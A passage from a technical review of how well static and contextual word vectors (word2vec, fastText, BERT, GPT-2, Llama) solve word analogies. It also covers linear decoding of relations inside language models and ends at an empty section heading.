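*Polish phonology and morphology through the lens of distributional semantics* (2026) supports the idea that a word's usage carries much of its grammatical information. The study trained a classifier to predict categories such as part of speech from a word's vector. fastText vectors were more accurate than word2vec vectors by 10.5 points on average, but word2vec always beat the baseline of guessing the most common category, and the general pattern of results was the same for both. However, a classifier can use information that isn't stored as parallel offsets, so these results show only that word2vec vectors encode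 the categories.

### Derivation, where letters help most

Derivation is the natural place to look for an effect of spelling, since whole-word vectors do badly on it and the suffixes are regular. *Wide range screening of algorithmic bias in word embedding models* (2019) tested published vectors on BATS. Google's word2vec vectors scored 68% on inflection and 17% on derivation, and the best of four GloVe sets scored 64% and 18%. A fastText set trained on 600 billion words scored 85% and 32%, and one trained on 16 billion words scored 92% and 42%. The amount of text doesn't explain the second set's lead over the first, but the kind of text could explain part of it.

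Dufter and Schütze (2019), in *Analytical Methods for Interpretable Ultradense Word Embeddings*, give the figures needed to separate closeness from accuracy. They compared fastText with Google's word2vec vectors on the 80,000 first words of each set. "Same side" is the average cosine between words on the same side of a relation, such as two verbs in the past tense. The accuracy is for LRCos, the rule that multiplies a classifier's output by the similarity to b:

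| BATS relations | Within pairs, word2vec → fastText | Same side, word2vec → fastText | LRCos, word2vec → fastText |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inflection | 0.63 → 0.75 | 0.23 → 0.50 | 88% → 97% |
| Derivation | 0.44 → 0.63 | 0.21 → 0.46 | 44% → 80% |
| Encyclopedic | 0.35 → 0.48 | 0.36 → 0.49 | 34% → 45% |
| Lexicographic | 0.45 → 0.62 | 0.18 → 0.38 | 18% → 26% |

The two words of a pair are closer together in fastText than in word2vec, as the spelling explanation predicts, but the similarity between other words increases by more. On inflection, the cosine within pairs exceeds the same-side cosine by 0.40 in word2vec but only 0.25 in fastText. A higher cosine within pairs therefore doesn't by itself show that the right word is easier to find.

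fastText's accuracy is 11 points higher than word2vec's on encyclopedic relations and 8 points higher on lexicographic ones. Shared letters rarely help with these relations, so some of the lead must come from the training text or other settings. The lead on inflection is similar, at 9 points, but word2vec had only 12 points left to gain there. The lead on derivation is 36 points, probably because fastText's vectors use the letters in each word. With LRCos, accuracy rose from 7% for word2vec to 79% for fastText on pairs like *provide : provider*, and from 5% to 60% on pairs like *life : lifeless*. The LRCos classifier can recognise words ending in *-less* from their final character n-grams, and similarity to *life* then selects *lifeless*, so the method can answer the question without a vector offset.

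Accuracy on the currency analogies fell instead, from 56% with word2vec to 8% with fastText. In fastText, the average cosine similarity is 0.59 between two countries and 0.33 between a country and its currency. In word2vec the figures are much closer, at 0.42 and 0.37.

Irregular forms would be the clearest test, because *go* and *went* share no pieces. If fastText beat skip-gram on them after training on the same text, its advantage couldn't come from shared letters. None of these comparisons scores such forms separately. The past-tense category in the Google set mixes *swimming : swam* with *walking : walked*, and the "irregular" plurals in BATS are words like *wives*, which keep most of the letters of the singular. On those plurals, word2vec's LRCos accuracy is 13 points lower than on regular ones and fastText's is 16 points lower, too small a difference to show whether fastText's advantage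 comes from shared letters. Fournier and colleagues computed the PCS for several kinds of vectors besides word2vec, including GloVe and two sets trained with the help of dictionaries or knowledge bases, but not for fastText.

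## Contextual encoders reduced to one vector per word

A contextual encoder such as BERT gives a word a different vector in every sentence, so *king* has one vector in a report of a coronation and another in a report of a chess game. Analogy questions present words without sentences, so researchers reduce the encoder's output to one vector per word before running the test. They have used at least five methods, and the scores for the same model differ so much between them that a score for "BERT" means little unless the method is also reported.

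Three encoders appear in most comparisons. ELMo builds a first vector for each word from its letters and passes it through two layers that process the sentence in both directions. BERT has 12 layers, in which each word's vector depends on all the words in the sentence. It learns to predict hidden words. GPT-2 also has 12 layers but learns to predict the next word, so its vector for a word depends only on that word and the ones before it. Every layer outputs a vector for each word, so researchers have to choose which layer to use.

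### Five ways to get one vector

The method that needs the least computation uses no sentences. BERT and GPT-2 start from a table of token embeddings, which holds one fixed vector for each word piece. BERT's English table has about 30,000 pieces, so common words have their own entry and rarer words are split into several pieces. Wang and colleagues represent a split word by the average of its pieces' vectors. ELMo instead builds a vector from a word's letters, and this vector also doesn't depend on the sentence.

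Averaging takes the mean of the vectors that one layer of the encoder produces for a word across many sentences. The result depends on which sentences are used. Suppose the rodent sense of *mouse* has the vector (1, 0) and the computer sense (0, 1). If 80 of 100 sentences use the computer sense and the rest use the rodent sense, the average is (0.2, 0.8), which has a cosine of 0.97 with the computer sense and 0.24 with the rodent sense. With an even mix, both cosines are 0.71.

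Ethayarajh uses the first principal component instead. The program stacks a word's vectors as the rows of a matrix and finds the single direction that best captures them. If the vectors all point roughly the same way, this direction is close to that of their average. The component's sign is arbitrary, so the program must also choose between two opposite vectors, using the same rule for every word.

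One can also give the encoder the word alone, as if it were a complete sentence, and use the output as the word's vector. This is quick, but encoders learn from running text, so a single word is an unusual input. *Obtaining Better Static Word Embeddings Using Contextual Embedding Models* (Gupta and Jaggi, 2021) reports that such vectors did very poorly on standard word tests in a 2020 study by Bommasani and colleagues, while averaging the word's vectors across sentences did better.

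The last method uses the encoder as a teacher to train a new table of static vectors. Wang and colleagues start from skip-gram, which learns by predicting a word's neighbours from the word's own vector. They replace that vector with BERT's output for the word in its sentence, reduced to 300 numbers, and train a table of neighbour vectors to match it. After training, they keep only the table. Gupta and Jaggi instead predict each word from its sentence. They run either the sentence alone or the whole paragraph around it through the encoder, average the vectors of the words in the sentence, and train each word's static vector to match that average more closely than the vectors of ten random words do.

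In both versions, BERT's input includes the target word that the training tries to predict. Gupta and Jaggi acknowledge that hiding this word would be better, but it would mean running the encoder once per word instead of once per sentence. Their tables beat averaging on word similarity. The mean correlation with human ratings was 0.603 for a table trained with BERT and 0.543 for averages from BERT's best layer. Averaging also stopped improving as they added text.

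In *Probing Pretrained Language Models for Lexical Semantics*, Vulić, Ponti and colleagues (2020) tested 24 combinations of smaller choices about how to build each word's vector. They covered up to six languages and used the same 100,000 words as the fastText vectors they compared against. Averaging a word's vectors over several sentences worked better than feeding the word in alone, but 100 sentences were only slightly better than ten. Including the vectors of the special markers that BERT places at the start and end of a text made the results worse.

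The choice of layer had a larger effect. With words fed in alone, averaging the lower layers, up to the sixth, gave a correlation of 0.561 with human similarity ratings, compared with 0.218 for the top six layers. The best combinations matched or beat fastText on several tasks, including the BATS analogies.

### BERT, skip-gram and fastText on the Google set

Wang and colleagues trained their static vectors on one Wikipedia corpus of 1.1 billion words and averaged the encoders' top-layer output over the same text. These are their scores on the Google questions:

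| Vectors | Token embeddings | Average over sentences |
|---|---|---|
| ELMo | 39.8% | 49.1% |
| GPT-2 | 33.1% | 37.2% |
| BERT | 31.7% | 59.4% |
| XLNet, a later relative of BERT | 32.6% | 30.8% |

For comparison, skip-gram scored 43.5%, GloVe 45.3%, CBOW 58.4% and fastText 72.7%. The static table trained with BERT scored highest, at 75.8%.

Averaging adds 28 points for BERT and takes away 2 for XLNet, so it isn't a reliable improvement. Even averaged BERT is only a point ahead of CBOW, which has no layers and a window of a few words. The breakdown by relation is more informative:

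| Relation | Skip-gram | BERT, token | BERT, average | Table trained with BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital and country | 59.7% | 17.2% | 45.3% | 86.7% |
| City in state | 39.2% | 16.2% | 36.2% | 70.8% |
| Nationality adjective | 67.3% | 69.3% | 87.9% | 90.3% |
| Man–woman | 63.6% | 41.5% | 76.6% | 86.7% |
| Comparative | 53.4% | 55.2% | 80.4% | 91.7% |
| Superlative | 23.8% | 41.6% | 58.0% | 85.9% |
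| Plural noun | 38.5% | 28.3% | 90.6% | 92.2% |

Averaged BERT is far ahead of skip-gram on word forms and behind it on geography. Its 52-point lead on plurals is partly due to weak skip-gram vectors, since Levy and Goldberg's solved 72.2% of the plural questions. In Linzen's test, the nearest neighbour of the singular was the right answer 70% of the time. Wang and colleagues don't report this nearest-neighbour baseline, so averaged BERT's 90.6% on plurals may mostly show that *dog* and *dogs* have very similar averaged vectors.

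They attribute the token embeddings' weakness on capitals and states to the lack of context. This can only be part of the reason, because BERT also uses these embeddings to score its guesses for hidden words, so they do learn from contexts. Word pieces probably contribute. A name like *Astana* is likely to be split into several, and the average of pieces that also occur in unrelated words contains little information about Kazakhstan.

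The static table's success shows that 300 numbers per word are enough to encode both grammar and geography, and that BERT's output is a better training signal than skip-gram's single vector for the centre word. Its 86.7% on capitals doesn't show that BERT's own vectors contained the capitals in this form, because the table's training, like skip-gram's, relies on which words occur near which others.

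The encoder vectors that did worst on the Google set are slightly ahead on the SemEval pairs. BERT's token embeddings reach a correlation of 0.220 and averaged XLNet 0.232, compared with 0.191 for skip-gram and 0.195 for fastText. For SemEval, the program ranks given word pairs by the cosine between offsets and doesn't search a vocabulary, so much of the encoder vectors' deficit on the Google set may come from the search for the right word.

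### Context-specificity and anisotropy

Ethayarajh studied the geometry that makes this search difficult. For each word that appeared in at least five different contexts, he computed the average cosine similarity between its vectors in different sentences, which he called self-similarity. A value of 1 means that the word's vector points in the same direction in every sentence.

Self-similarity fell from the lower to the upper layers in all three encoders, and it was lowest in GPT-2. The variety of a word's contexts seems to affect self-similarity more than its number of meanings does. Function words such as *the*, *of* and *to* were among the most context-specific, although they have few senses.

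These cosines need a baseline because contextual vectors are anisotropic, meaning that they point in a narrow range of directions. In GPT-2, two random words had an average cosine of about 0.6 in layers 2 to 8 and almost 1 in the last layer. If unrelated words have an average cosine of 0.99, then a self-similarity of 0.95 means that a word's vectors in different contexts are less similar to each other than the vectors of unrelated words are. Ethayarajh therefore subtracts the average cosine of random words from each self-similarity.

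Anisotropy alone doesn't have to ruin an analogy score. Suppose that every vector contains the same amount of one shared direction, so that unrelated words have a cosine of c. Then the cosine of any two words is

cos(x, y) = c + (1 − c) · s(x, y)

where s(x, y) is their cosine after removing the shared direction. The 3CosAdd score of a candidate x becomes

c + (1 − c) · [s(x, b) − s(x, a) + s(x, a\*)]

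and the ranking of the candidates is the same as without the shared direction. The trouble starts when some words contain more of it than others, since these words are then close to everything. With c at 0.99, the informative part of the score has a weight of only 0.01, so tiny differences in the shared part can decide the answer.

Subtracting the average vector would remove most of the shared direction, but *Effect of Post-processing on Contextualized Word Representations* (2021) notes that most work uses contextual vectors without such processing.

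Ethayarajh also measured how much of the variation in a word's vectors their first principal component explains. After an adjustment for anisotropy, the average was under 5% in every layer of every model, and he concludes that a static vector would be a poor replacement for contextual ones. Even before the adjustment, he reports averages under 5% for ELMo and BERT, which is hard to reconcile with his formula. The formula divides the largest squared singular value of the matrix of a word's vectors by the sum of all the squared singular values, so for a word with n vectors the result can't be lower than 1/n, or 20% for a word seen five times. Averages under 5% would require typical words to have more than 20 contexts each.

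In any case, the component can be a useful vector even if it explains little of the variation between sentences. An analogy test depends on how the components of different words compare with each other:

| Vectors | Google | MSR |
|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 18.9% | 31.2% |
| fastText | 20.3% | 28.9% |
| ELMo, layer 1 | 17.0% | 32.6% |
| ELMo, layer 2 | 13.0% | 26.8% |
| BERT, layer 1 | 23.6% | 38.9% |
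| BERT, layer 12 | 18.4% | 30.7% |
| GPT-2, layer 1 | 5.2% | 8.1% |
| GPT-2, layer 12 | 2.0% | 2.1% |

BERT's first layer beats both static models on both sets, and its upper layers do worse, in line with Vulić and colleagues' results. GPT-2 almost fails. Ethayarajh's explanation is that the principal components of highly context-specific vectors make poor word vectors, which fits the ranking of both the models and the layers.

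GPT-2's failure also depends on how its vectors are reduced to one per word, because Wang and colleagues got 37.2% by averaging its outputs. They averaged over a corpus of 57 million sentences, whereas some of Ethayarajh's words had only five contexts. The sentence affects a word's vector most in GPT-2, so a vector built from only a few sentences probably still depends heavily on them.

### Why two studies rank BERT and fastText differently

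FastText beats averaged BERT by 13 points in Wang and colleagues' test, but BERT beats fastText by 3 points in Ethayarajh's. Most of the disagreement disappears when the comparison uses the same layer. Wang and colleagues used BERT's top layer, and in Ethayarajh's results for that layer, fastText also leads on the Google set, by 20.3% to 18.4%. BERT's advantage comes from the lower layers, which Wang and colleagues didn't test.

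The questions probably differ as well. Ethayarajh's very low scores suggest that his vocabulary lacked many of the words in the Google set, as discussed for GloVe in the section on vocabulary. Questions about rare capitals and currencies would drop out first, leaving a larger share of questions about word forms and common words, on which averaged BERT does best.

The static vectors also have different origins. Wang and colleagues trained all of theirs on the text they used for averaging, while Ethayarajh gives no training details for his. His fastText vectors do slightly worse than GloVe on MSR, which contains only word-form questions. Because fastText uses letter sequences, it should do better on these questions, so the result is another sign that something other than vector quality limits his scores.

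These results don't support a general ranking of BERT and fastText. The finding that a lower layer of BERT gives better word vectors than its top layer is more robust, because Ethayarajh and Vulić et al. both reached it despite using different reductions, sentences and question sets.

### Token embeddings on BATS

Fournier and colleagues compared word2vec and GloVe with the token embeddings of BERT and GPT-2 on the 40 relations of BATS. Here is the 3CosAdd accuracy, first with the input words forbidden as answers and then with them allowed:

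| Vectors | Inflection | Derivation | Encyclopedic | Lexicographic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| word2vec | 68.6% → 9.9% | 15.8% → 0.5% | 19.8% → 20.3% | 6.3% → 0.6% |
| GloVe | 64.5% → 22.4% | 16.7% → 2.2% | 28.1% → 12.2% | 8.0% → 0.8% |
| BERT tokens | 56.8% → 1.8% | 28.8% → 22.9% | 4.1% → 7.3% | 0.2% → 1.5% |
| GPT-2 tokens | 11.9% → 1.9% | 35.9% → 24.8% | 1.4% → 5.0% | 0.3% → 1.1% |

GPT-2's token embeddings score highest of the four on derivation but close to zero on facts and dictionary relations. Their derivation score also falls little when the program is allowed to return input words, while word2vec's falls almost to zero.

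Word pieces could produce both results without any knowledge of meaning. Suppose that a model splits *kindness* into *kind* and *ness*, and *sadness* into *sad* and *ness*, and that a split word's vector is the average of its pieces, as in Wang and colleagues' test. Let the three pieces have unrelated vectors of length 1. For "kind is to kindness as sad is to ...", the cosines with the 3CosAdd target are:

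- *sadness*: 0.96
- *sad*: 0.79
- *kindness*: 0.23

The correct answer ranks above even the input words, because both offsets consist mainly of the vector for *ness*. Their cosine is 0.85, and offsets of equal length need only 0.5 for the correct answer to rank above b. Mismatched pairs such as *kind : sadness* have offsets with a cosine of only about 0.25, so the pairing consistency score (PCS) would be high too. GPT-2's PCS for derivation is .732, higher than word2vec's .679. The shared suffix is enough to explain this, although GPT-2 may also have learned something about how people use such words. Common inflected forms such as *walked* are more often single pieces, so the effect is smaller for inflection.

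Encyclopedic relations show a different pattern. BERT's token embeddings score 4.1% on them and word2vec scores 19.8%, yet the two have almost the same PCS, .569 and .559. BERT's offsets match capitals to the right countries about as weakly as word2vec's do. The token embeddings seem to lack other properties that help 3CosAdd reach a correct answer, such as the closeness of *France* and *Paris*.

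### Do repeated answers explain the rising scores?

Some scores rise when the input words are allowed as answers, even though the program then has more wrong answers to choose from. Banning the input words makes a question impossible when its correct answer is one of them, as in Rogers and colleagues' example where *snow* and *sugar* are both *white*. Fournier and colleagues don't test whether such repeated answers cause the increases, but the way the test works leaves few other explanations.

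Allowing the input words as answers adds three candidates and leaves the other candidates' scores unchanged. The added candidates can lower the rank of a correct answer that isn't an input word but can't raise it, so a question can change from wrong to right only if its answer is an input word. For GPT-2's encyclopedic score to rise from 1.4% to 5.0%, at least 3.6% of the questions must have such an answer, assuming that nothing else about the scoring changed.

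BATS has many relations in which pairs share an answer, including colours, languages, nationalities and occupations. The increase is not good evidence that the vectors contain these facts, because a program that repeated a\* for every question would solve all the questions with repeated answers and no others. Reporting accuracy separately for questions with and without repeated answers would show whether GPT-2's vectors do better than that.

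### Turkish

English has few word forms, so it is a mild test of grammar. Sarıtaş, Öz and Güngör (2024), in *A Comprehensive Analysis of Static Word Embeddings for Turkish*, compared the methods in a language that adds long chains of suffixes to its words. They trained static vectors on about 1.4 billion words and used a Turkish BERT and a Turkish ELMo that others had already trained. The scores are mean reciprocal ranks, with zero for any answer outside the top ten:

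| Vectors | Verb suffixes | Noun suffixes | Semantic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skip-gram | 0.609 | 0.329 | 0.551 |
| CBOW | 0.612 | 0.380 | 0.414 |
| fastText | 0.697 | 0.371 | 0.303 |
| GloVe | 0.549 | 0.144 | 0.460 |
| ELMo, average | 0.237 | 0.162 | 0.078 |
| BERT, average | 0.038 | 0.036 | 0.034 |
| Static table trained with BERT | 0.771 | 0.499 | 0.391 |

The table trained with Gupta and Jaggi's method scores highest on questions about both kinds of suffix, but scores below skip-gram, GloVe and CBOW on questions about meaning. The Turkish BERT was trained on 4.4 billion words, three times as many as the static models, which may explain some of the advantage on suffixes. The table's semantic score is also hard to interpret because a third of the semantic questions contained a word missing from the table.

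Averaged BERT scores almost nothing on the Turkish questions, compared with 59.4% on the English ones. Sarıtaş and colleagues suggest that averaging wrongly treats everything in a paragraph as related to the word. But averaging over sentences worked well in English for Vulić and colleagues, so the cause is more likely specific to this setup, such as the choice of layer or the splitting of long Turkish words into many pieces.

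The vectors still contained the information. A small neural network given the same averages labeled parts of speech with 93.1% accuracy, level with the best of the other vectors. All the vectors did well on that task, so it is a weak test. Still, a network can learn which of the 768 numbers to use, while a cosine weighs them all equally, so a large component shared by every word can hide the differences between words.

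### Newer models, one word at a time

Mahajan and colleagues fed single words to 11 models, took the final layer's output, averaged over the pieces, and compared the results with word2vec and GloVe. Their BATS scores by type of relation, with 3CosAdd, extend the comparison to larger models. The last column shows how often the word nearest to b, with no example pair, was the right answer on inflection questions. (The paper describes this rule as searching near a\*, but scores this high are possible only near b.)

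| Vectors | Inflection | Derivation | Encyclopedic | Lexicographic | Inflection, b only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADA-002 | 76.1% | 67.7% | 11.5% | 9.7% | 27.6% |
| SBERT | 46.1% | 39.3% | 4.6% | 7.3% | 30.2% |
| LASER | 43.1% | 43.4% | 2.2% | 2.2% | 19.8% |
| LLaMA2 | 23.0% | 27.1% | 5.5% | 2.3% | 13.0% |
| LLaMA3 | 7.9% | 9.9% | 1.1% | 0.9% | 10.0% |
| SimCSE | 4.0% | 4.5% | 0.8% | 0.7% | 5.6% |
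| word2vec | 77.5% | 31.9% | 13.7% | 6.2% | 39.4% |
| GloVe | 72.0% | 35.1% | 26.2% | 6.0% | 32.4% |

OpenAI's embedding model ADA-002 matches word2vec on inflection and is twice as accurate on derivation, but it is less than half as accurate as GloVe on facts. Its advantage over the static vectors is therefore almost entirely on word forms, as with GPT-2's tokens. SBERT and LASER, which produce sentence vectors, also do relatively well on derivation and poorly on facts.

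SimCSE and the open language models LLaMA3, Mistral and OLMo all do worse with the example pair than without it, so the offset hurts their accuracy. Their low scores don't show that they encode less grammar than word2vec. A model like LLaMA3 uses its final layer to predict the next word, so its vector for an isolated word may describe what is likely to follow the word more than the word itself. Mahajan and colleagues suggest that SBERT benefits from contrastive training, which teaches a model to tell similar sentences from dissimilar ones. But SimCSE is also trained this way and scores near the bottom, so this can't be the whole explanation.

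### What a single vector leaves out

The reduction preserves grammatical relations better than other kinds. Averaged BERT vectors solve 80% to 91% of the Google questions on comparatives and plurals, and even BERT's token embeddings have a PCS of .821 for inflection, close to word2vec's .851. A word's form affects nearly every sentence it appears in, so averaging over sentences preserves information about that form.

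An encoder's input vectors contain information about spelling before it reads any context. In *Dissecting Contextual Word Embeddings*, Peters, Neumann and colleagues (2018) examined ELMo and two similar models with different architectures. In all of them, the word layer built from letters represented almost nothing but word structure. The next layers represented local grammar, and information about meaning appeared mainly above the word layer. A high derivation score for a fixed input vector may therefore come from letters or word pieces that related words share.

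Accuracy is lowest on facts, though the encoder may still hold them. In *Static Embeddings as Efficient Knowledge Bases?*, Dufter, Kassner and Schütze (2021) asked BERT to complete sentences such as "Paris is the capital of ...", choosing only from answers of the right kind, such as countries. BERT was right 39.6% of the time. When they instead gave BERT each name alone and picked the candidate with the nearest vector, accuracy was much lower at every layer. With the sentence as context, BERT can retrieve facts that aren't reflected in how close the isolated vectors are.

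fastText scored 41.2% on the same task by choosing the candidate nearest to *Paris*, without any information about the relation. Its vocabulary had a million entries. With 30,000 entries, about the size of BERT's, it fell to 16.4%. Static vectors store a fact like this as the closeness of two names, which works only if each name has its own vector. BERT builds names from pieces as it reads, and its accuracy stayed the same however many pieces a name had, whereas fastText's fell when it had to average the pieces. That ability to combine pieces is lost when a researcher looks up token embeddings and averages them.

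The example pair also has a different effect when the model is given it as text. *How to Query Language Models?* (2021) prompted models with example pairs from the BATS relations and a missing word to fill in, then compared their accuracy with that of Gladkova and colleagues' GloVe vectors. Two versions of BERT didn't beat GloVe, but the largest version of ALBERT, a variant of BERT, beat it by a wide margin. The largest gains were on derivation and the lexicographic relations, where no set of vectors in the comparisons above reaches 10% with 3CosAdd.

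Some of ALBERT's lead may come from having several example pairs, which also helps offset methods, and the models could answer only with words in their own vocabulary. But synonym pairs have no common offset for a vector method to use, while a model given "sofa" next to "couch" can infer what they have in common.

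## Offsets inside large language models

A generative language model such as GPT-2 or Llama starts from a fixed vector for each token (a word or word piece) and changes it layer by layer. Each layer has an attention part, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward part, which works on one token at a time. Both add their output to the vector, and the running total is the token's hidden state. After the last layer, the model uses the final token's hidden state to predict the next token.

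A relation such as country and capital doesn't need to exist as an offset in the embedding lookup table, because the model can compute it in its layers. Researchers have looked for offsets both in the hidden states and in the vectors that layers add to them.

### A vector that turns Poland into Warsaw

Because the hidden state is a running total, one can check which word the model would predict after any layer. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Language Models Implement Simple Word2Vec-style Vector Arithmetic*, did this for questions such as "What is the capital of Poland?", each preceded by one solved example. In GPT-2 Medium, the top prediction changed from *Poland* after layer 18 to *Warsaw* after layer 19 because of a vector added by the feed-forward part of layer 19. Adding the same vector to a state whose top prediction was *China* changed the prediction to *Beijing*.

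To test this more widely, they wrote nonsense prompts such as "table mug free China table mug free China table mug free". The model predicts *China* next, and nothing in the prompt suggests a capital. They replaced the feed-forward output of the last six layers with the saved vector. The right capital became the top prediction for 21.3% of the countries, and its average rank rose from about tenth to about third. Vectors obtained the same way capitalised a word in 53.5% of cases and produced the past tense in 7.8%.

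The vector had no real effect on 37% of the countries, and in the larger model GPT-J the method worked well only for capitalisation. Merullo and colleagues also found no sign of the mechanism where several words share an answer, as when countries share a language, and little sign of it for noun plurals. Models can retrieve facts through a constant shift, but evidently they also use other methods.

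### A matrix plus a shift

Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, tried a more flexible map. Take the prompt "Miles Davis plays the", which GPT-J completes with *trumpet*. Let s be the hidden state of *Davis* at a middle layer and o the final state from which the model predicts *trumpet*. The approximation is

o ≈ βWs + b

W is a matrix that records how much each number in o changes when each number in s changes slightly. The researchers computed it from the model and averaged it over eight examples. The shift b is also an average, and β is a constant that corrects W, which tends to underestimate the changes.

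An invented example shows why the matrix matters. Suppose that a musician's state has three numbers, for trumpet, guitar and nationality:

| Musician | State | Answer | Offset to the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miles Davis | (1, 0, 2) | trumpet (1, 0, 0) | (0, 0, −2) |
| Jimi Hendrix | (0, 1, 2) | guitar (0, 1, 0) | (0, 0, −2) |
| Cat Stevens | (0, 1, −2) | guitar (0, 1, 0) | (0, 0, 2) |

The states for Hendrix and Stevens need opposite offsets to reach the same word. Adding one constant vector to both can't work, because it leaves them just as far apart. A matrix that multiplies the third number by zero sends all three musicians to the right instrument. Matrices can also handle relations that run both ways, such as opposites. If adding d leads from *hot* to *cold* and also from *cold* to *hot*, then d must be zero, but a matrix can swap the two words by reversing the sign of one number.

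The shift b adds what the answers have in common, for example that an instrument comes next, and the matrix adds the part that depends on the musician. The offsets between countries and capitals in word2vec mostly acted like b, since they pointed to capitals in general.

Hernandez and colleagues tested 47 relations, using only facts that the model completed correctly. They measured faithfulness, the share of new subjects for which the map predicts the same first token as the full model. For 48% of the relations, the map matched the model on more than half of the subjects. A constant shift from s to o did worse. A map computed from the token embeddings instead of a middle layer also did worse, which suggests that the early layers add much of the information that the map uses. *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (2026) supports this by showing that, in five models, a subject's attributes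 were much easier to read linearly from the middle and late layers than from the input embeddings.

The map also captures something that the model uses. Hernandez and colleagues inverted it to find edits to a subject's state that would change the model's answer, and these edits tended to be more successful for relations with more faithful maps (correlation 0.84). But no linear method exceeded 6% faithfulness on the relation between a company and its chief executive, although GPT-J correctly named 69 chief executives.

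### Word forms need the matrix

Xia and Kalita (2025), in *Linear Relational Decoding of Morphology in Language Models*, repeated the experiment on BATS pairs and also tested the map's matrix and shift separately. In GPT-J, the matrix and shift together matched the model in 95% of cases across 14 word-form relations, and the matrix alone in 90%. On the other relations, the figures were 61% and 40%. A shift alone couldn't reproduce the word forms, but it did much better on the colours of things. In a test of Llama-7b in several languages, it scored 45%, compared with 19% for the matrix alone and 70% for both together.

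This doesn't necessarily contradict the results for static vectors, where word forms have the most consistent offsets, because the two tests use the offset differently. In word2vec, *walk* and *walked* are in the same space, so the offset only has to change the tense. Here the map leads from a word's state in a middle layer to the state that predicts the next word. A constant shift can indicate that a past tense comes next, but it can't carry over which verb it is. For colours, the same shift towards a few common colour words is often enough. The shift can therefore fail for verbs even if *walk* and *walked* have a consistent offset within one layer.

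Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation*, asked why linear maps work for some relations and not others. They tested OLMo-3-7B and measured each map's faithfulness, or how often it agreed with the model. Faithfulness was 87.5% for a map from countries to capitals and 7.5% for one from people to their fathers. They then built a readout from the prompt "... is known for", which doesn't specify a relation, and checked how highly it ranked the model's answers. Across 28 relations, this ranking had a correlation of 0.74 with faithfulness. A linear map apparently works best when the subject's state already makes the answer prominent.

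The map from a first name to a gender was more faithful than the readout predicted, probably because there are only two possible answers. Faithfulness counts only the first token, which inflates some scores. For 54 of 91 people, the model's answer to which university they attended began with "University", so a map can match that token without identifying the institution.

### Separating meaning from spelling

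These maps test whether a relation is roughly linear, which is a weaker requirement than forming a parallelogram. In *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces*, Feucht, Wallace and Bau ran the classic analogy test on the hidden states of Llama-2-7b. They put a short phrase before each word, such as "She travelled to" before *Athens*, and took the hidden state of the word's last token at a chosen layer. Then they computed Athens − Greece + China and checked whether *Beijing* was the nearest word.

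With the raw states, accuracy was 47%. Feucht and colleagues suspected that information unrelated to meaning, such as spelling, was interfering. To filter it out, they used attention heads, the small units that make up the attention part of a layer. According to *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (2025), token induction heads copy the exact tokens of earlier text, while concept induction heads copy the meaning of words. Each head has a matrix that determines which information it passes on. The researchers added up the matrices of the 80 strongest concept heads and multiplied every hidden state by the sum, which raised accuracy to 80%.

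A simple calculation shows how much interference can matter. Suppose that each state is the sum of a meaning vector m and a spelling vector t, all of length 1, and that the meanings form a perfect parallelogram. The target is then

m(Beijing) + t(Athens) − t(Greece) + t(China)

The spelling vectors in the target don't cancel, and none of them is the one for *Beijing*. If they are at right angles to everything else, and the meanings of *Beijing* and *China* have a cosine of 0.6, the target has a cosine of 0.35 with the full state of *Beijing* and 0.57 with that of *China*. Without the spelling vectors, the target's cosine is 1 with *Beijing* and 0.6 with *China*. The arithmetic on meaning is therefore correct, but the spelling in the raw states obscures the result.

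The token heads give the opposite filter, which works best for changes such as *code : coding* and *quick : quickly*. Offsets worked for plural nouns in either space, but for third-person verb forms only in the spelling space, perhaps because those forms reflect grammatical agreement more than meaning. As a control, the researchers added up the matrices of all the attention heads. This did worse than the selected heads on most of the 14 Google categories, but not on adverbs, comparatives or superlatives. The filters also needed only a small part of the state, since accuracy held up with just 256 of the 4,096 directions.

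Accuracy on currencies was much lower without the phrase "You will have to pay in" before the word, since a word like *real* isn't clearly a currency on its own. Accuracy on the common capitals was slightly higher without a phrase.

The 80% score isn't comparable with the scores for static vectors. The only candidates were words in the same category, at most 46 for the common capitals, so few wrong answers remained once the program had found the right country group. However, the program could return the input words, and many of its errors were input words. In the BATS test by Mahajan and colleagues, which had about 80,000 candidates, the same model scored 14.5%.

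### The same question in words

A language model can also take the question as text, such as "Denmark is to krone as Mexico is to". In *Hyperdimensional Probe*, Bronzini, Nicolini and colleagues (2025) gave six models prompts in this form, using pairs from the Google set and BATS and some arithmetic problems. The most likely next token was correct for between 8% of questions (Llama 4 Scout) and 48% (the 32-billion-parameter OLMo-2). Mahajan and colleagues got 5.3% on BATS using vectors from a smaller, earlier OLMo model, but the models and questions differ too much for the gap to show how much posing the question as text helps.

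The scores also depend on the prompt's format. Llama 4 Scout is the largest of the six models, yet it often predicted a space instead of a word. It had the right answer among its five most likely tokens about half the time. For "king is to queen as son is to", OLMo-2 ranked a question mark first and *daughter* 37th. A prompt with several solved examples would make the expected kind of answer clearer.

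A neural network trained to decode the hidden states found the right word in 83% of cases, and Bronzini and colleagues argue from this that the states contain many of the missing answers. The evidence is weaker than it seems, because the test questions reworded the training questions but used the same word pairs. The network could have learned in training that *Mexico* goes with *peso*, and then needed only to detect *Mexico* in the state.

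Feucht and colleagues offer a cleaner comparison because they tested both methods on the same model and tasks. On capitals, arithmetic with the filtered states was as accurate as giving Llama-2-7b five solved examples and asking for the next answer. On present participles, such as *look : looking*, the arithmetic did worse. A model that answers in text can solve these easily by copying the letters and adding an ending. *Modelling Analogies and Analogical Reasoning* points out that anyone given *try : trying* can complete the invented verb *zoop* as *zooping* without knowing what it means. The vector test can give that answer only if *zooping* is among the candidates.

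For semantic relations, Liu and colleagues collected ratings, which avoid the problem of exact matching. Five of six models, including GPT-5-mini, received higher average ratings than people on the same questions, mostly because people's less common answers lowered their average. The advantage disappeared when the researchers compared only the models' and people's most frequent answers.

They also looked for parallelograms in the hidden states of the four open models. Offset similarity there predicted people's ratings with coefficients between 0.033 and 0.094, compared with 0.19 in GloVe, and the coefficients were lower still when the words appeared inside the analogy sentence. These figures average over layers and use unfiltered states, so they may miss a structure like the one Feucht and colleagues found. But they show that a model can give good answers without an obvious parallelogram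 in its raw states.

### How a model can answer when its vectors fail

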